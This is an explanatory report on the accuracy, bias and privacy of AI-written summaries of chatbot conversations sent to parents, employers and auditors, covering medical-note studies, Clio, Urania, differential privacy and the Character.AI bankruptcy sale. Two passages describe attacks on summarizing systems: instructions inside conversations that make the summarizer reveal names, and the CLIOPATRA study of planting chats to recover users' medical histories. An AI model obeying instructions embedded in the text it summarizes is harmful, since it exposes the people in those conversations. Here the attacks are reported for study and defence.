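Omission is the most common weakness of the summaries in several of these studies, and it can make a summary misleading even when every sentence is true. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, which covered 62 patients' charts, staff gave 84% of the summaries high marks for accuracy but gave 45% a negative score for leaving out relevant information.

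The errors reported in newer work are often subtle. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) examined 103 summaries and found few complete fabrications. Typical mistakes were wrong dates, events in the wrong order, and poorly supported claims that a symptom was improving or worsening. The last kind would matter most to a parent, who would react very differently to "is eating less" and "is eating less than before but improving".

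In the comparison of AI and clinician summaries of simulated records, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in those by other clinicians. This is a good argument for AI summaries in a clinic, where somebody has to write a summary anyway. It is a weaker argument for sending summaries to parents, who could instead receive alerts only in serious cases, or nothing at all.

Counseling would be a closer comparison than medicine, since people confide in counselors as they do in chatbots, but the nearest evidence is the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews with social workers. Those interviews show that serious errors occur, but not how often. Several of the medical figures come from models of 2024 or earlier, and current models are much stronger, so today's error rates are probably lower. The same kinds of error are likely to persist even as the rates fall, since Anthropic was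 still warning of exaggeration in August 2026.

### Differences by gender, race and language

A tool can be accurate on average and still treat some people worse than others. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested this with the care records of 617 older people in London. A model rewrote each record, changing only the person's gender. Rickman then had four models summarize both versions, so any consistent difference had to come from the summarizing model.

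Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences between men and women on any measure, but those by Google's Gemma did. Gemma used "unable" 373 times in summaries about men and 276 times in those about women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, the man had a "complex medical history" and the woman was living alone in a town house.

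The models rarely invented details. Across all four models and about 1.6 million opportunities to do so, Rickman found only 18 medical terms that weren't in the original records. Gemma mostly played down women's needs by leaving out details or choosing vaguer words. A parental tool with the same tendency could report a boy's skipped meals as "is not eating" and a girl's as "has some concerns about food".

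Both models were small and from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about today's products. Its main value is the method, which a company can repeat cheaply on test conversations whenever it changes its model. Llama 3's result shows that the bias isn't inevitable. A parent could never detect the bias, because they see only their own child's summary and not the version with the gender changed.

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) also found racial differences in AI summaries of life-story interviews. The models were less likely to identify self-awareness as a value in Black men's stories, and they emphasized work for Black women but leisure for white women. Larger models did not necessarily do better. Psychologists who reviewed the summaries also noticed that the models gave too little weight to emotionally important events. This could affect any teenager who mentions something painful in one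 sentence of a long chat about homework.

There is less evidence about language. In Clio's test with invented conversations, accuracy ranged only from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. But Claude wrote those conversations, so the test provides little evidence of how Clio handles dialect or teenage slang. Tamkin and colleagues list slang and sarcasm among the things Clio may misinterpret.

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* examines something closer to a spoken language barrier. In simulated consultations, an interpreter made 20 planned or identifiable errors, and two AI scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into their notes. The scribes repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician's, perhaps because the audio also included the clinician's original English. The study covers human interpreters,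 not dialect, for which direct measurements are lacking. Still, it suggests that summaries will contain more errors for people whose words reach the model through another layer of software or translation.

### Whether readers notice errors

Doctors can catch a mistake more easily than parents because they took part in the conversation. Of the 960 AI-drafted notes for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data, doctors left 14.9% unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Some of the unchanged notes may have been perfect, so these figures don't prove that anyone missed an error. But differences that large suggest that some doctors checked much more thoroughly than others.

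*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* examined 50 AI drafts and found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who used that draft to write their final notes, five removed the false treatment and the least experienced left it in. One error is too little evidence for a general rule about experience, but parents have no experience checking AI summaries.

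The omissions in the same study were harder to judge. When the six physicians wrote the notes by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases. The researchers concluded that those details were probably unimportant. It's also possible that people overlook the same things models leave out, in which case a human check would not find many omissions.

Doctors rely on knowing what happened when they correct AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that they often change names, doses and details of tests. A parent who reads the wrong medicine name in a summary of a child's chat has no way to know that it is wrong. Fluent writing makes this problem worse. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking tools in dentistry and other healthcare, points out that AI notes read fluently even when they contain an error that could change a patient's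 treatment.

Some professionals miss errors even when they have access to the facts. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that some social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study spent a few minutes checking a document, while others spent hours. One said that wrong names and a conversation about someone's cat had ended up in a child's official file. Parker adds that a slight but persistent gender bias may be harder to spot than a plain falsehood.

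An overseer who cannot see the conversation therefore cannot be the main safeguard against distortion. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a report makes the parent responsible for finding mistakes without giving them a way to do it.

### Comparing judgments from transcripts and summaries

To measure fidelity, a company can have one group of reviewers judge a sample of conversations from the transcripts while another group judges the same sample from the summaries. Both groups need to answer the same narrow question, such as "Should an adult talk to this child within a day?" for a parent's alert or "Does somebody need to delete client data?" for the security team. Asking "Is this summary accurate?" is less useful, because reviewers may approve a summary that leaves out the most important fact, even though every sentence in it is true.

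No reviewer should see both the transcript and the summary of the same conversation, because remembering one would affect their judgment of the other. At least two people should read each transcript, and a more experienced reviewer should settle any disagreement, as in the study by Asgari and colleagues. The people who read the summaries should resemble the real audience, because psychiatrists may guess correctly from a vague summary that would mislead an ordinary parent.

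Suppose the company tests 100 conversations and the transcript readers judge 10 of them serious. The summary readers flag 7 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90.

| | Serious, from the transcript | Not serious, from the transcript | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged from the summary | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Not flagged from the summary | 3 | 81 | 84 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two groups agree on 7 + 81 = 88 conversations, so the company could advertise 88% agreement. But recall is only 7 ÷ 10, or 70%, so three children in danger would get no help from the summary. Precision is 7 ÷ 16, or about 44%, so more than half the flags are false.

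Agreement is misleading here because most conversations are harmless. A reader who flagged nothing would agree with the transcript readers on 90 conversations out of 100, more than the real readers' 88. One correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Given how often each group flags a conversation, chance alone would produce agreement of (0.10 × 0.16) + (0.90 × 0.84), or about 77%. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.77) ÷ (1 − 0.77), or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Recall and precision are more useful than kappa because they show whether the errors are missed dangers or false alarms.

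Ten serious conversations are too few to measure recall reliably. If summary readers catch 7 of 10, the true recall could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. The company should therefore include extra serious conversations in the sample, but it must then recalculate precision for ordinary use, where they are rarer. If only 1 in 100 were serious, precision would fall to about 7%.

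The company can learn what to fix by reading the transcripts of the missed and wrongly flagged conversations. If the three missed cases all involve a remark late in a long chat, the model is probably leaving out later messages. If most of the nine false flags come from short stories, it is treating fiction as fact. The company should also have a second group read the transcripts. If that group recognizes only 8 of the 10 serious cases, some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the judgment, not from the summary.

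This test requires people to read private conversations, so it needs its own justification. A company can use conversations that people donated for the purpose, along with invented ones for dangers where real examples are too rare or sensitive to collect. Invented conversations alone would not be enough, because they are tidier than real ones.

### Remedies and their cost to privacy

Adding a "nothing notable" option takes the least work. Anthropic recommends it for any question that would otherwise require an answer about every conversation. It also suggests having a separate classifier pick out the worrying conversations first, and describing only those. Both would improve privacy as well as accuracy, because the overseer would learn nothing about the ordinary conversations. But "nothing notable" could falsely reassure overseers, so the company should tell parents that it means only that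 the software found no sign of a listed danger, not that their child is well.

Some evidence suggests that such an option helps. Asgari and colleagues revised their instructions so that the model gave a problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript didn't mention it. Across 25 notes, major inventions fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10, but the revision also changed format and style, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the "unknown" option. Another change, having the model first break the transcript into separate facts and then write the note from those, raised major inventions to 25. A company should therefore test every remedy, including those that seem obviously right.

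Short quotations help readers judge how serious a remark was. If a summary quotes "I skipped lunch again" instead of reporting "disordered eating," a parent doesn't have to imagine the severity. A quotation can also mislead if it comes from a story or omits the joke that followed, so it needs a few words of context.

Quotations reveal more private information than any other remedy here. A child's exact words convey tone and may include another person's name or an angry remark about the parent who is reading. The company should quote only the sentence that led to the alert, and only when the danger already justifies telling the parent. It should never quote the client list to the security team, because that would copy the data the team is trying to contain. Instead, the summary could point to the place in the conversation where the list appears, which only an authorized reviewer could open.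 The breast surgery summaries used such references, and staff rated 85% of the summaries highly for citing their sources. A reviewer can use references to check what a summary contains, but not to find what it left out.

A summary can also state what is uncertain. An alert might read, "Your child mentioned skipping meals four times this month. One of these may have been about a character in a story." Specific doubts are more useful than a figure like "80% confident", which a parent can't interpret and the model may have got wrong. But an uncertain statement about something sensitive can expose a person almost as much as a definite one. A manager who reads that an employee "may be discussing a health condition" will remember the health condition. When the danger justifies sending an alert, it should be worded carefully to reflect any uncertainty, but labeling a guess as uncertain never justifies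 sending one that would otherwise stay private.

The monitored user could correct many of these errors, because they know what they meant. The 15-year-old can explain that the narrator of a story is not a real person, and the employee can explain that the threatening email came from a customer. Users are less likely to point out an omission that protects them, so their corrections are better at preventing overreaction than false reassurance.

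Correcting a summary can also expose private information. To explain that a passage was fiction, the teenager may have to reveal a story they had shown to nobody. The company should send such explanations to its reviewer and pass on only the result, such as a withdrawn alert. It should then delete the explanation so that it doesn't become another record of the teenager's private life.

A teenager in danger might try to hide it when commenting on a draft summary. The user should therefore be able to comment on the draft but not block it, and a reviewer should decide what to send. If the summary is about repeated remarks about meals, a few hours would be enough time for the user to comment. If a teenager has described a plan for suicide, the company should alert the parent at once and deal with any correction afterwards.

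## Checking what a summary gives away

Even accurate summaries can leak private information, so a company still has to check them. A summary can identify someone who should have stayed anonymous, such as a caterer whose debts appear in an auditor's statistics. It can also reveal to an overseer something meant for another setting, such as an employee's question about medical leave. Removing names helps only with the first problem, because in the second the overseer already knows who the person is.

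### The employee's conversation without the name

Suppose a company takes the summary that called J. Novak resentful, deletes the guesswork and replaces the name with a label:

> User 2340 shared confidential client records with an AI tool. The user has also asked about medical leave and is drafting a grievance against a manager.

The security team can't yet tell who this is. But if the breach is real, an analyst will probably look up the name to get the list deleted, and will then also know about the employee's leave and grievance. By contrast, "J. Novak pasted about 180 client names into the company's AI assistant" identifies the employee, but if the team needs the name, it leaks nothing.

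| | Identifying an unknown person | Telling a known recipient too much |
|---|---|---|
| Where it usually happens | Aggregate summaries for auditors | Alerts, topic lists and narrative summaries for parents and employers |
| Example | "A caterer in Leeds owes £40,000" | "J. Novak asked about medical leave" |
| What helps | Removing identifying details; large groups | Leaving the fact out; choosing another recipient |
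| How to test it | Ask an outsider to work out who it is | Compare the summary with what that recipient should know |

A summary can identify someone without naming them. Anthropic tests its published data against a "motivated intruder", a standard from the UK's data protection regulator. The intruder is a competent person who uses any public source to identify someone, and Anthropic assumes they also have the best AI models. They can succeed without narrowing a group to one person. Anthropic considers narrowing a group to 20 real people much worse if the topic is ending a relationship than if it is swimming. A single minimum group size therefore protects people less well when the topic is more sensitive.

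Totals can also reveal a number a company withheld. In one of Anthropic's examples, a report on 100 conversations puts 70% under "low" frustration and 29% under "medium", so exactly one conversation must be "high". Anthropic does not count working out the missing number as a privacy harm unless it exposes someone. If the report covered a small team, a manager might well guess who the frustrated person was.

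### Names that models fail to recognize

Many summarizing tools rely on a model to find names and leave them out. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put the names into two-sentence texts that could describe either a person or a thing, and asked 12 models to find the personal information. Recall was 20–40% lower for these names than for more recognizable ones. Even the strongest models missed or misclassified up to 20% of the unusual names on average.

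In a hypothetical example from the paper, a company circulates a summary of a meeting in which people discussed two employees, Williams and Albanir. The model removes "Williams" but leaves "Albanir" because it misclassifies the name as a reference to Albania. An employee with a rare name would therefore get less privacy than a colleague with a common one.

Ordinary instructions in a conversation can make a summary more likely to reveal names. If a user asks a chatbot to rewrite a passage but keep one word unchanged, the summarizing model may follow that instruction too, even if the word is someone's name. When Pham and colleagues tested Clio's prompts on texts with such instructions, unusual names became up to four times as likely to appear in the output.

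These are deliberately hard cases, so the rates don't apply to names in general. Newer models usually recognized more of the names. A company can remove the account holder's own name with an exact text search, without relying on a model's judgment, but it has no list of names to search for when friends, relatives or clients appear in the conversation.

### Whether models can judge what a recipient should learn

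To avoid telling a known recipient too much, a model has to recognize when a fact is suitable for one person but not another. In 2024, the ConfAIde benchmark tested models' judgments about privacy, and PrivacyLens tested what a model disclosed while carrying out a user's task. Later research comes closer to the problem of writing for an overseer, but much of it measures something slightly different.

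*IDP-Bench* (2026) focuses on information about people other than the user, such as the manager in the grievance. It also reports that in an earlier test, CI-Bench, models could understand the context of an exchange but struggled when the exchange covered several topics or changed context. The employee's conversation does both. Pham and colleagues reviewed earlier benchmarks and similarly found that models protected direct identifiers reasonably well in simple situations but leaked a significant amount of private information in complex ones.

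*CI-Work* (2026) applies contextual integrity to workplace assistants. Its test cases include information that is relevant to a task but inappropriate to share with the person who will receive the result. A model could realistically fail such a test, because if it looks for everything relevant to an employee's conduct, it would naturally include the grievance.

*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) isolates the effect of the recipient. In one template, a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic health condition, and Jordan has given permission to share it. Only the person asking changes: a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. A company could test its own summaries this way by requesting separate summaries of the same conversation for the security team, the personnel department and the line manager.

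What a recipient should learn depends on the setting as well as their job title. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) includes people who may receive a fact in another setting but not in the current one. Its four types of situation apply to the employee's question about medical leave.

| Does the situation call for the fact? | Is the recipient entitled to it? | Example | Share it? |
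|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A security analyst investigates the client list | No |
| No | Only in another setting | A personnel officer who handles leave joins that investigation | No |
| Yes | No | A colleague opens the employee's leave application by mistake | No |
| Yes | Yes | The personnel officer processes the application | Yes |

An access rule that checks only job titles would wrongly let the personnel officer in the second row see the leave question.

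*How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* (Hughes, Ma and Aletras, 2024) tested six models on summaries of medical, legal and other documents. Even with instructions or extra training to protect privacy, the models frequently included identifying information, and summaries that people wrote for the same purpose protected it significantly better. The models are now old, and the study measured whether summaries revealed people's identities, so it does not show whether a model would leave the grievance out of a summary for the security team. No published test seems to measure whether models leave out the right information when summarizing for parents or employers.

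A company can test what its summaries give away by inventing conversations that each contain one fact the recipient needs and one the recipient shouldn't see. It should count how often the summaries include each kind of fact, because a model that withheld everything would get a perfect privacy score but be useless.

Counting stated facts would miss what a reader can infer. To catch this, the company could write pairs of conversations that are identical except that one includes a draft grievance. Readers would see one summary from each pair, chosen at random, and guess whether it came from the version with the grievance. If the summaries revealed nothing, between 43% and 57% of 200 guesses would usually be right. If 70% were right, something in the wording, such as a remark about the employee's tone, would be revealing the grievance.

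### The dispute over Clio's privacy

Clio is meant to prevent people from being identified, and outsiders have tested it more thoroughly than most such tools. It has four layers of protection: it leaves private details out of each conversation's summary, drops small groups of conversations, leaves private details out of each group's description, and runs a final privacy check. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that no single layer is perfect, and rely on all four together.

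An audit of 5,000 conversations scored the material for privacy at each stage and found no private information in the final group descriptions. Each description covers many conversations, so the sample of descriptions was much smaller. If every group had at least 50 conversations, there were at most 100 descriptions. Finding no private information in 100 descriptions would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The audit looked for accidental leaks, and a determined attacker might find more.

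For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave the group descriptions it planned to publish to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available if needed, and could not identify any user. They did link one group to a popular open-source software project, because the group's description contained phrases distinctive to that project. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the software, but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording.

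The review is good evidence that the published descriptions don't reveal private information to someone who only reads them. But the reviewers could not influence the system's input, and the data excluded business accounts, where a distinctive phrase could point to one company's internal tool.

#### Recovering medical histories

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attacker who does more than read the summaries in *CLIOPATRA*, a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They ran a copy of Clio on their own computers, using invented medical chats mixed with real chats from a public collection. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker could recover the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with nearly 100% precision. When the system analyzed more conversations, such as 100,000, fewer chats were vulnerable, but precision stayed high.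 Automated privacy checks like Clio's last layer failed to detect major leaks.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on its real service. An outsider would have to plant conversations without knowing a study's question or dates, and those conversations would have to be picked in a random sample of very heavy traffic, meet the minimum group sizes, and pass human review. Anthropic describes the effort as "far out of proportion to the reward". When the researchers reported the problem privately, Anthropic also acknowledged the general risk and described defenses it was exploring.

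Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot makes an attack more plausible, because outside researchers and people they know may learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic's threat model considers dishonest researchers, but mainly as people who might design a harmful study. Annamalai and colleagues conclude that users' privacy depends mostly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations, possibly millions, and they cite a claim that malicious actors already do this routinely. They want privacy audits to assume a stronger attacker than seems most likely today.

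Both sides have a commercial interest. One of the three researchers works at Google, which has developed an alternative to Clio, and Anthropic is defending its own tool. Anthropic is probably right that an ordinary Claude user faces a far lower risk than 65%. But the experiment shows that the four layers can fail together, and that much of the protection comes from the large number of users. An employer that ran a similar tool on all the AI conversations of 500 employees would have far fewer users and no random sampling, so it could not cite Anthropic's argument or the Imperial review as evidence that its own reports were safe.

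### Differential privacy

Tamkin and colleagues judged that formal guarantees were difficult to apply to a tool that writes detailed descriptions. The best-known formal guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the published result. The software adds enough randomness that every possible result would be almost as likely if that record had never existed. Formally, a procedure *M* is differentially private if

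Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

for every set of possible results *E*, and for every two collections of records *x* and *x*′ that differ by one added or removed record. The number ε, often called the privacy budget, sets the limit, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. The number δ allows a small departure from the limit and can be zero.

For example, suppose a collection has 100 conversations about bankruptcy, or 99 without the caterer's. Before publishing the count, the software adds a random whole number, which is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving at each step.

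| Published count | Probability with the caterer | Probability without the caterer |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 99 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 101 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

In each row, one probability is exactly twice the other, so *e*^ε is 2 and ε is about 0.69. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance the caterer's conversation was included could be at most two-thirds sure after seeing the count. This limit holds no matter what else they know about the caterer or what computer they use. The count is still useful because it is wrong by more than three only one time in 12.

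#### What the guarantee costs

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a Google system that applies differential privacy to chatbot conversations. It groups similar conversations, as Clio does, but adds randomness when it chooses the groups' centers and counts their members. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system also adds randomness to the keyword counts, and a second model writes each group's description from the most common keywords alone. Because the second model never sees a conversation, it can't repeat the caterer's story, even if someone tricks it.

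Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the simplified version's topics Urania also found. Each total below is the sum of the budgets for grouping, keyword counts, group sizes (1) and building the keyword list (1).

| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy guarantee | None | 90.7% | Not given |
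| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% | About 3,700 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% | About 3,300 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% | Not given |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% | About 300 |

Between the two loosest settings, the number of groups fell by only 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect the system was consistently dropping certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. This would especially worry an auditor looking for rare failures, because bad advice about bankruptcy and jointly owned homes could disappear while common subjects such as programming remained.

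When a model compared Urania's surviving descriptions with those from the simplified Clio, it preferred Urania's in 62–70% of cases, perhaps because they were more concise. But when it scored each kind separately on a scale of 1 to 5, both averaged below 1.4, so the preference is weak evidence of their quality.

Even the "high privacy" setting has a weak formal guarantee. With ε at 5, *e*^ε is about 148, which in the worst case would raise someone's certainty that a conversation was included from 50% to more than 99%. Actual leakage may be much lower, and Urania did better than the simplified Clio in a basic attack that Liu and colleagues tried. Still, a company that advertises differential privacy should publish its ε, because the term alone guarantees very little.

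A larger sample allows a much stricter guarantee. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. It published about 800 groups with a total ε of at most 0.04, which would raise someone's certainty from 50% to about 51%. A single count with that ε would typically be wrong by about 25, which hardly matters in a group of 30,000 but is nearly as large as a group of 30. The study described broad uses such as marketing and teaching, so it does not show that such a strict guarantee would preserve the rare cases an auditor needs.

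Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for a person with several conversations in the sample. If the caterer had 25 conversations in a sample with ε at 0.04, the combined limit would be *e*^1, or about 2.7, compared with 1.04 for one conversation. Liu and colleagues leave protection for all of a user's conversations to future research. Other researchers are working on the loss of detail, and *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods that offer strict guarantees.

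#### Why it cannot protect one known person

Differential privacy adds randomness so that a result barely depends on any one person's conversation. But a summary of J. Novak's conversation is useful only if it depends on what Novak wrote. With enough randomness to protect Novak, the security team would receive nearly the same report whether or not Novak had pasted a client list.

An alert to a parent has the same problem. Suppose a company wants to alert 90% of parents whose child has written about a crisis, using the ε of 0.69 from the counting example. Those parents would have a 10% chance of getting no alert. Under the guarantee, that chance could be at most twice as high, or 20%, for parents whose child had never used the chatbot, so the company would have to alert at least 80% of them too.

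Differential privacy can still help when a large employer wants to know how often its staff use an assistant for each kind of task. When a summary is about a known person, the only protection is to choose carefully which facts to include, who receives them and on what conditions.

### The summary as a second record

A summary creates a new record, even if it goes to the right person and contains only what they need. The company and the overseer may each keep a copy. If the 15-year-old deletes the conversation about meals, the alert may remain in the parent's email for years. In a custody dispute, one parent's lawyer might demand it from the other. An employee's lawyer could similarly ask a court for the security team's alerts.

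Courts can already order companies to produce conversations, as OpenAI found with its 20 million logs. A summary adds to the risk because it can outlast the conversation and includes a judgment the user never wrote. Summaries are also easier for a thief to use. Someone who steals a million transcripts has to search them for secrets, while a table of names and labels such as "possible disordered eating" is ready to use for blackmail. This difference is shrinking as AI makes transcripts easier to search.

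#### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and offered its users' chat histories as part of a sale. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduced a court notice announcing the sale of "all or substantially all" of its assets. In November, it signed a $10 million contract with a new company called Smirks and Pangs. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) examined the filed contract, which required a court order letting the chats and account data move without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's promises about users' privacy would expire when the sale closed. The contract allowed for higher bids at an auction on December 1.

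Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected on November 23 to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The buyer would not have to honor deletion requests and could resell the data. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. Hong's Fortune article, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026), also reported that the contract put no privacy limits on the buyer.

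The data included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. A risk score is a very short summary of a person. Whatever the company's reason for creating the scores, a new owner could use them to find vulnerable users without reading any chats.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denied that this was a sale of user data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move with the service so that people could keep using their accounts, and that the sale would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. As of December 5, the sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was set for December 7 and 8.

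Excluding minors addresses the most serious objection, though a teenager who registered with a false age might still be included. Continuing the service is a better reason to transfer chats than selling them to advertisers, since many users want to keep their histories. But adults who confided in a "therapist" character did so under one company's promises. Under contextual integrity, the sale changes both the recipient and the transmission principle, so a buyer should at least have to keep those promises and let people delete their chats before the transfer.

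#### How long to keep a summary

If a company deletes its summaries, whoever later buys or inherits its data can't misuse them. The company could generate a parent's topic list when the parent opens it and store nothing afterwards. It would need to keep an alert long enough for the family to act and for the teenager to dispute a mistake, perhaps a few weeks. The security team may need a record that it removed the client list, but that record doesn't have to include the rest of the employee's conversation.

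Nobody can check a summary after the company deletes it. A parent who complains that the company missed a crisis, or an employee who alleges that a false alert led to dismissal, may need the record as evidence. The company could keep disputed summaries separately until it resolves the complaint and delete the others automatically. It should set this schedule before any dispute begins, because it may not lawfully destroy records once it expects a lawsuit over them.

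## How people behave when they know they are monitored

A summary can only cover what the monitored user writes. Someone who learns that a parent or employer may see a summary can carry on as before, avoid sensitive subjects, or switch to an unmonitored tool. If they avoid those subjects or switch tools, the parent or employer may receive a reassuring summary because the problem no longer appears in the monitored conversations.

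Suppose 100 teenagers in crisis use a chatbot whose detector has 90% recall, as in the earlier example. If all of them write freely, it flags 90. If knowing about the alerts leads 30 of them to hide the crisis or go elsewhere, it flags 63 of the remaining 70, which is 63% of all the teenagers in crisis. The company would still measure 90% recall, because it can test the detector only on conversations that took place. The 30 would also miss any help the chatbot might have offered.

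Researchers do not seem to have published any study in which they told chatbot users that a parent, school or employer would see summaries of their conversations, then measured what the users wrote. Most of the evidence therefore comes from families, clinics, schools and workplaces, where monitoring takes other forms.

### Chatbot users

Some users tell chatbots private things that they might hold back if they were monitored. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a student described typing long messages to ChatGPT when overwhelmed, including fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend. One teenager in the Reddit posts that Berkane and colleagues studied confided in ChatGPT but did not tell parents or friends. If that teenager stopped because a parent might find out, nobody would know about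 the problem.

There are signs that some users would leave if they were monitored. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who quit a platform after it restricted the account and asked for a face scan. The user feared hacking and identification. This is one person's account, and it concerns proof of age rather than reports to parents, but it shows that a measure meant to protect young people can drive one away.

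Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, warn that strict limits on an AI teaching assistant may push students to other AI models, where teachers can't observe them. The 885 programming students in the study could turn off the limits and see a full solution. Half did so for at least one of three problems, and 14% did so for all three. Low-performing students, the ones a teacher would most want to know about, were more likely to do so. Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure how many students would have left without this option, and they studied limits on help, not monitoring.

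People's reactions also depend on what the overseer learns. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 330 secondary school students in China which information an AI mathematics tutor could use. About 75% would let it use the steps in their working and 73% their frequent mistakes, but only 35% would let it use whether they were paying attention. Only 8.5% refused everything on the list. The students might allow less if the information went to a parent rather than the tutor, but they clearly distinguished facts about their work from facts about themselves. Children should therefore object less to a report that they struggle with fractions than to one about their mood.

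### Parents who ask and parents who watch

In 2000, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr pointed out that nearly all the studies linking close parental monitoring to better behavior in children had measured what parents knew, not what they did to find out. Psychologists had long believed in that link because of these studies. In two samples of Swedish adolescents, Stattin and Kerr found that what children chose to tell their parents predicted the parents' knowledge better than the parents' efforts to gather information did. *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?* (Aks, Schwarz-Torres and colleagues, 2025) reviews the debate that followed.

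Researchers still use Stattin and Kerr's questions. In *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems*, adolescents in 12 cultural groups rated, from "never" to "always", how often they hid things from their parents and how often they told their parents about their evenings. They also answered the question "How often do your parents ask you what happened during your free time?" Asking about a child's free time is much less intrusive than reading the child's messages, so we can learn little from these studies about what happens when a parent receives a secret report.

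Later Swedish research, summarized in *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing*, found that children's disclosure was the strongest predictor of parents' knowledge and that parents often overestimated how much they knew. Parents' questions did not protect children as disclosure did, and could even make outcomes worse, especially for adventurous teenagers and those who got on badly with their parents.

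These are correlations, and causation could run in either direction. A parent may ask more questions because a child has started drinking, which would make questions look harmful even if they helped. A warm relationship could also lead a teenager to talk more and behave better without either causing the other.

Following the same families over time removes some of this uncertainty. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* compared each family with itself at different times. When parents asked more, their children disclosed more, and vice versa, so questions don't necessarily make teenagers more secretive. But a 2013 study of Dutch families by Skyler Hawk and colleagues reported that parents who invaded their children's privacy later knew less about them. The difference may be that teenagers can choose how to answer a question but have no say when a parent searches their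 phone.

Some teenagers want more oversight. *Do Parents Meet Adolescents’ Monitoring Standards?* asked 519 adolescents aged 12 to 17 to compare their parents with a "good parent". Between 5.5% and 25.8% thought their parents should monitor them more, and between 8.5% and 23.8% thought less, depending on the subject, such as money, health or telephone use. Those who wanted more monitoring told their parents less and took more risks. Some of these teenagers might welcome an alert, though the survey didn't ask about one.

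#### Monitoring that works without information

Aks and colleagues accept that most of what parents know comes from their children, but they argue that monitoring can help without adding to that knowledge. If a parent turns on location tracking and never opens the app, the child may still avoid trouble because the parent *could* look. By the same reasoning, a weekly topic list could change a teenager's behavior even if the parent never read it.

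Researchers found only three published studies that tested how much of monitoring's effect came through knowledge. The share ranged from 6% to 34% where they could calculate it. The best of the three studies followed 780 young people from sixth to eighth grade. Knowledge accounted for 15% of the link between monitoring and less drug and alcohol use, and 34% of the link between monitoring and less delinquency.

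The rest of the effect is much less certain than those percentages suggest. Across the three studies, only four of 16 tests showed a statistically significant link between monitoring and behavior that was separate from knowledge. In two of those four, more monitoring went with *more* substance use. Parents may have been reacting to substance use that had already begun, but these results are poor evidence that monitoring by itself protects children.

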